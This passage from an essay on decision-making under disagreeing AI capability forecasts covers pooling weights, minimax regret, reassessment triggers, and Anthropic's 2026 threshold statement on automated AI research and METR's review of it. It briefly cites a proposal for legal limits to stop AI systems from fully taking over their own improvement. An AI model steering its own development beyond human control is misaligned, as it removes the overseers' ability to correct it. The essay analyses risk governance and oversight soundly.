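At L = 20, even the panel's 0.20 is four times the cutoff, so no choice of weights could change the decision. Weights matter only if L is between 1.25 and 5, and the choice between the two averages matters only if L is between about 1.85 and 2.17. Even in that narrower range, picking the wrong average adds little to the expected loss. If L is 2 and the right probability is 0.54, waiting has an expected loss of 1.08 instead of 1. The added loss is much larger if one of the extreme sources is right. At a true probability of 0.80,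 waiting has an expected loss of 1.60.

A planner may therefore gain more from estimating L than from refining the weights. A planner who thinks L is equally likely to be 2 or 20 should use the average, 11, as long as the size of the loss is unrelated to the chance of a crossing. The cutoff is then 0.09, and the forecasts from all four sources are again high enough to justify acting. The precaution's effectiveness matters as much as L. If the precaution prevents only half the loss, the cutoff doubles, to 0.10 at L = 20, and at L = 2 the precaution is never worth taking.

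### What an average can hide

Planners often need to know which safeguards they can finish in time, and an average of forecast dates is a poor guide to that. The analyst in the earlier example expected a crossing in 18 months (standard deviation 3) and the panel expected it in 48 (standard deviation 12), so the average is 33 months. If the two sources are equally likely to be right, the chance of a crossing between months 30 and 36 is only about 5%.

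Suppose a developer can choose between a security project that takes 24 months and a weaker one that takes 12. Averaging the two distributions gives a 50% chance that a system crosses the threshold before the longer project is finished, but only about a 1% chance that it does so before the weaker one is. The developer might well start with the weaker project, although someone who looked only at the average date would choose the longer one and expect to finish nine months early.

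Dropping an outlying source can also remove the case that matters most. Suppose nine sources give a 2% chance of a crossing and a tenth gives 50%. The plain average is 6.8%, which is above the 5% cutoff for acting at L = 20. Without the tenth source, the average falls to 2%. The median of all ten is also 2%, and their logarithmic pool is 2.9%. The outlier may be wrong, but the planner can act without believing it, because slightly more than 6% of the weight in a weighted average is enough for it to push the forecast above the cutoff. Climate scientists similarly kept the hot models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes.

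Weights that improve average accuracy can make these decisions worse. Suppose sources C and D forecast many questions, 90% of which have a true probability of 0.50 and 10% a true probability of 0.08. C gives 0.50 and 0.03, and D gives 0.65 and 0.08. Over 100 questions, C's expected log score is about 0.3 below that of a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, and D's is about 4.2 below. With enough questions, stacking gives C about 91% of the weight, so the combined forecast for the rarer events is 0.034. At L = 20 the planner therefore waits, for an expected loss of 1.6 instead of 1. Following D alone would have led to the right decision on every question, despite its worse score.

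The planner could instead score each source by the losses from the decisions it would have led to. The sources' scores would differ only on questions where their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. In this example, the expected difference in loss would reach twice its standard error after about 330 such questions, far more than anyone has on record for capability thresholds.

### Deciding without a single probability

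Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that decision-makers don't need to settle on one prediction. He is an economist who works on partial identification, in which data and credible assumptions narrow a quantity to a set of values rather than a single one. If researchers know the outcomes for 80% of a population and half of those are positive, the positive share of the whole population lies between 40% and 60%. A bigger sample with the same proportion of outcomes missing would not narrow that range. Assuming that the missing outcomes resemble the known ones would give exactly 50%, but Manski warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

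The earlier malware example illustrates this for a capability threshold. An extrapolation gave a 95% chance that a system would solve the hardest task. Three experts gave an 85% chance that a system that solved it would be over the threshold, and two gave 15%. Weighting the five experts equally produced a forecast of 54%. A forecaster who accepts that either group could be right, and assumes nothing about systems that fail the task, can conclude only that the probability of the system being over the threshold is between 14% and 86%.

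One of Manski's main examples is climate modeling, where almost every method combines the models into one projection, although nobody has found an unambiguous way to rank them. He thinks modelers do this partly because they believe policymakers need a single projection. In 2021, he and two colleagues proposed keeping all the credible models and choosing a policy that performs reasonably well under each.

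One way to do that is to choose the action with the best worst case (the maximin rule). Another is to compare each action with the best one available under each model, and choose the action whose largest shortfall is smallest (minimax regret). In the running example, we can treat the four forecasts as four models that could each be right, and set L to 2.

| Action | Cost if the probability is 0.20 | Cost if it is 0.80 | Largest regret |
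|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Maximin favors acting, because its worst case is 1.0, compared with 1.6 for not acting. Under minimax regret, the two options tie. If the planner can take half the precaution for half the cost and half the benefit, the largest regret falls to 0.3, which is the lowest possible. Manski recommends this kind of diversification because it limits the damage from either mistake. But some safeguards can't be divided this way, since half of a security system may stop no attackers.

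An advantage of both rules over averaging is that duplicate forecasts don't affect the decision. If a third analyst fits another curve to the trend data and gets 0.78, the lowest and highest forecasts stay the same, and so does the decision. The planner therefore doesn't have to decide how much weight the extrapolations deserve.

The planner still has to decide which models to admit, though, and that choice can settle the matter. For a choice between acting and waiting, minimax regret says to act when

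(lowest forecast + highest forecast)/2 > 1/L.

This is the same as pooling the forecasts with half the weight on the lowest, half on the highest and none on the others. Maximin puts all the weight on the highest. With nine forecasts of 2% and one of 50%, the midpoint is 26%. At L = 5, the cutoff is 20%, so the minimax-regret choice is to act because of a single source. Excluding that source reverses the decision, while adding another hundred forecasts of 2% would make no difference. A weighted average at least limits a source's influence to its weight.

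Manski accepts that the set of models is subjective and calls choosing it a "meta-decision" that depends on the context. He also says that this kind of decision theory does not cover possibilities nobody has listed. It is still useful to check which action is best under each credible source before pooling the sources. If the same action is best under all of them, as at L = 20, the planner doesn't need to settle the weights. Otherwise, the planner needs to judge how plausible the extreme sources are, and weighting them allows a more graded judgment than either admitting or excluding them.

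### Scenarios and triggers

In RAND's study of artificial general intelligence forecasts, Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate. Defense planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the researchers think governments should treat rapid AI progress the same way. This helps planners take seriously a future that most forecasters consider unlikely. But agencies with limited budgets cannot prepare for everything, and deciding which scenarios are plausible enough to prepare for means setting a cutoff, even if nobody states it.

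Sarma and colleagues also recommend forecasts conditional on what decision-makers do, because a 20% chance of an event doesn't show whether a given action would change it. This matters for precautions that make a harmful crossing less likely without ruling it out. If a precaution lowers the chance from 0.54 to 0.34, it reduces the expected loss by 0.20 × L and is worth taking only if L is above 5. A planner who looked only at the 0.54 would act at any L above 1.85.

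Their most practical suggestion is to agree in advance on triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. A good trigger can make the choice of weights unnecessary. Suppose it gives timely warning of a share d of crossings and a false alarm in a share f of the cases where no crossing comes. A planner who takes the precaution only after a warning pays, on average,

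p × [d + (1 − d)L] + (1 − p) × f.

With L = 2, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the expected loss from using the trigger is 0.98 for extrapolation A, 0.94 for B, 0.54 for the evaluation-based estimate and 0.32 for the panel. Each is lower than the expected loss from either acting now or never acting, so all four sources support using the trigger.

That agreement depends on how early the warning comes. If the trigger gives timely warning of only 30% of crossings, acting now is best under both extrapolations, the trigger is best under the evaluation-based estimate, and doing nothing is best under the panel's forecast, so the planner must again weigh the sources. At L = 20, even the better trigger is slightly worse than acting now under the panel's forecast and much worse under the others.

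### Anthropic's threshold statement

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is meant to trigger a response, but the company has acknowledged that its warnings can come late. Zinner compares three versions of its filing for investors. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had happened before. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future systems and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current systems. It also wrote that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which is a good reason to let a forecast trigger the response.

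Anthropic's policy does not specify how confident the company must be to "expect" a doubling of progress. In ordinary usage, the word suggests a probability above one half. If being unprepared would be twenty times as bad as having to prepare, the company should begin preparing when the probability reaches 5%. Anthropic compares the pace of progress both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of systems. Automation must also plausibly explain enough of the doubling that a continued trend would probably bring even greater acceleration. A forecaster could therefore be confident about the pace but much less confident about its cause.

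The earlier public evidence made the threshold seem further away than Anthropic's private analysis did. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

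An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but it doesn't justify much confidence that the true figure is. If the estimate had the same proportional uncertainty as METR's later range of 1.3 to 3, the chance that the true figure was at least 2 would be about 47%, or somewhat less given Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July systems were low, but considers it plausible that those systems had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

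By November 10, the public had METR's estimate of faster progress and a summary of the reasons for it. According to a list that Mowshowitz quotes, METR's staff had seen much more, including forecasts of a future system's metrics. But Lorica reports that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased AI systems.

Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing some material, including the forecasts of future systems, which were probably the evidence most directly related to the company's stated reason. Anthropic also did not tell investors which future systems it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR examined much of the evidence, but it did not review the determination itself because it had published its assessment five days before the filing.

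Three weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced systems so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying that the company had also delayed the first stage of training its next system by at least six weeks. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard for alignment and security, not to an incident, so the threshold statement may not have caused it. In the essay it quotes, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

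Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders therefore know roughly how far the delay set Anthropic back, but they don't know what probability or loss Anthropic had in mind. The same delay could make sense for a company that sees a 5% chance of an enormous loss or a 90% chance of a much smaller one. Companies with these different beliefs would need to make different decisions when new evidence arrives.

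A published weighting would have shown the probability and how much each kind of evidence contributed to it. In an invented example, observed trends give a 30% chance that Anthropic had met its definition, a staff survey gives 50%, and forecasts of future systems give 90%. Weighting the three equally gives 57%, but leaving out the forecasts lowers this to 40%. Readers would then know that the determination depended on forecasts they could not see. If the figure had stayed above 50% without the forecasts, the redactions would have mattered much less.

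It would also have shown how far Anthropic still relied on weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized the company's February risk report for using a survey about how staff used AI. METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the wording and detail of the questions, and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. Outsiders could have objected if Anthropic had given a similar survey a third of the weight in November, or stopped arguing about the survey if it had been given almost none.

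Disclosing a probability and a few weights would reveal far less to competitors than disclosing training data or the predicted scores of an unreleased system. But outsiders could not use them to check the inputs, and a company could choose weights to justify a decision it had already made. METR's staff could reduce that risk by confirming that the company recorded its weights beforehand and that the inputs were the ones it used.

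A stated probability would also let outsiders score the forecast later, if Anthropic named a period and a measure of progress. They have nothing definite to score if the company says only that the threshold has been met because of what it expects. A single resolved forecast would tell us little about Anthropic's judgment. But if several developers published such probabilities every few months, forecasters would have more to learn from than three survey questions about OpenAI's risk levels.
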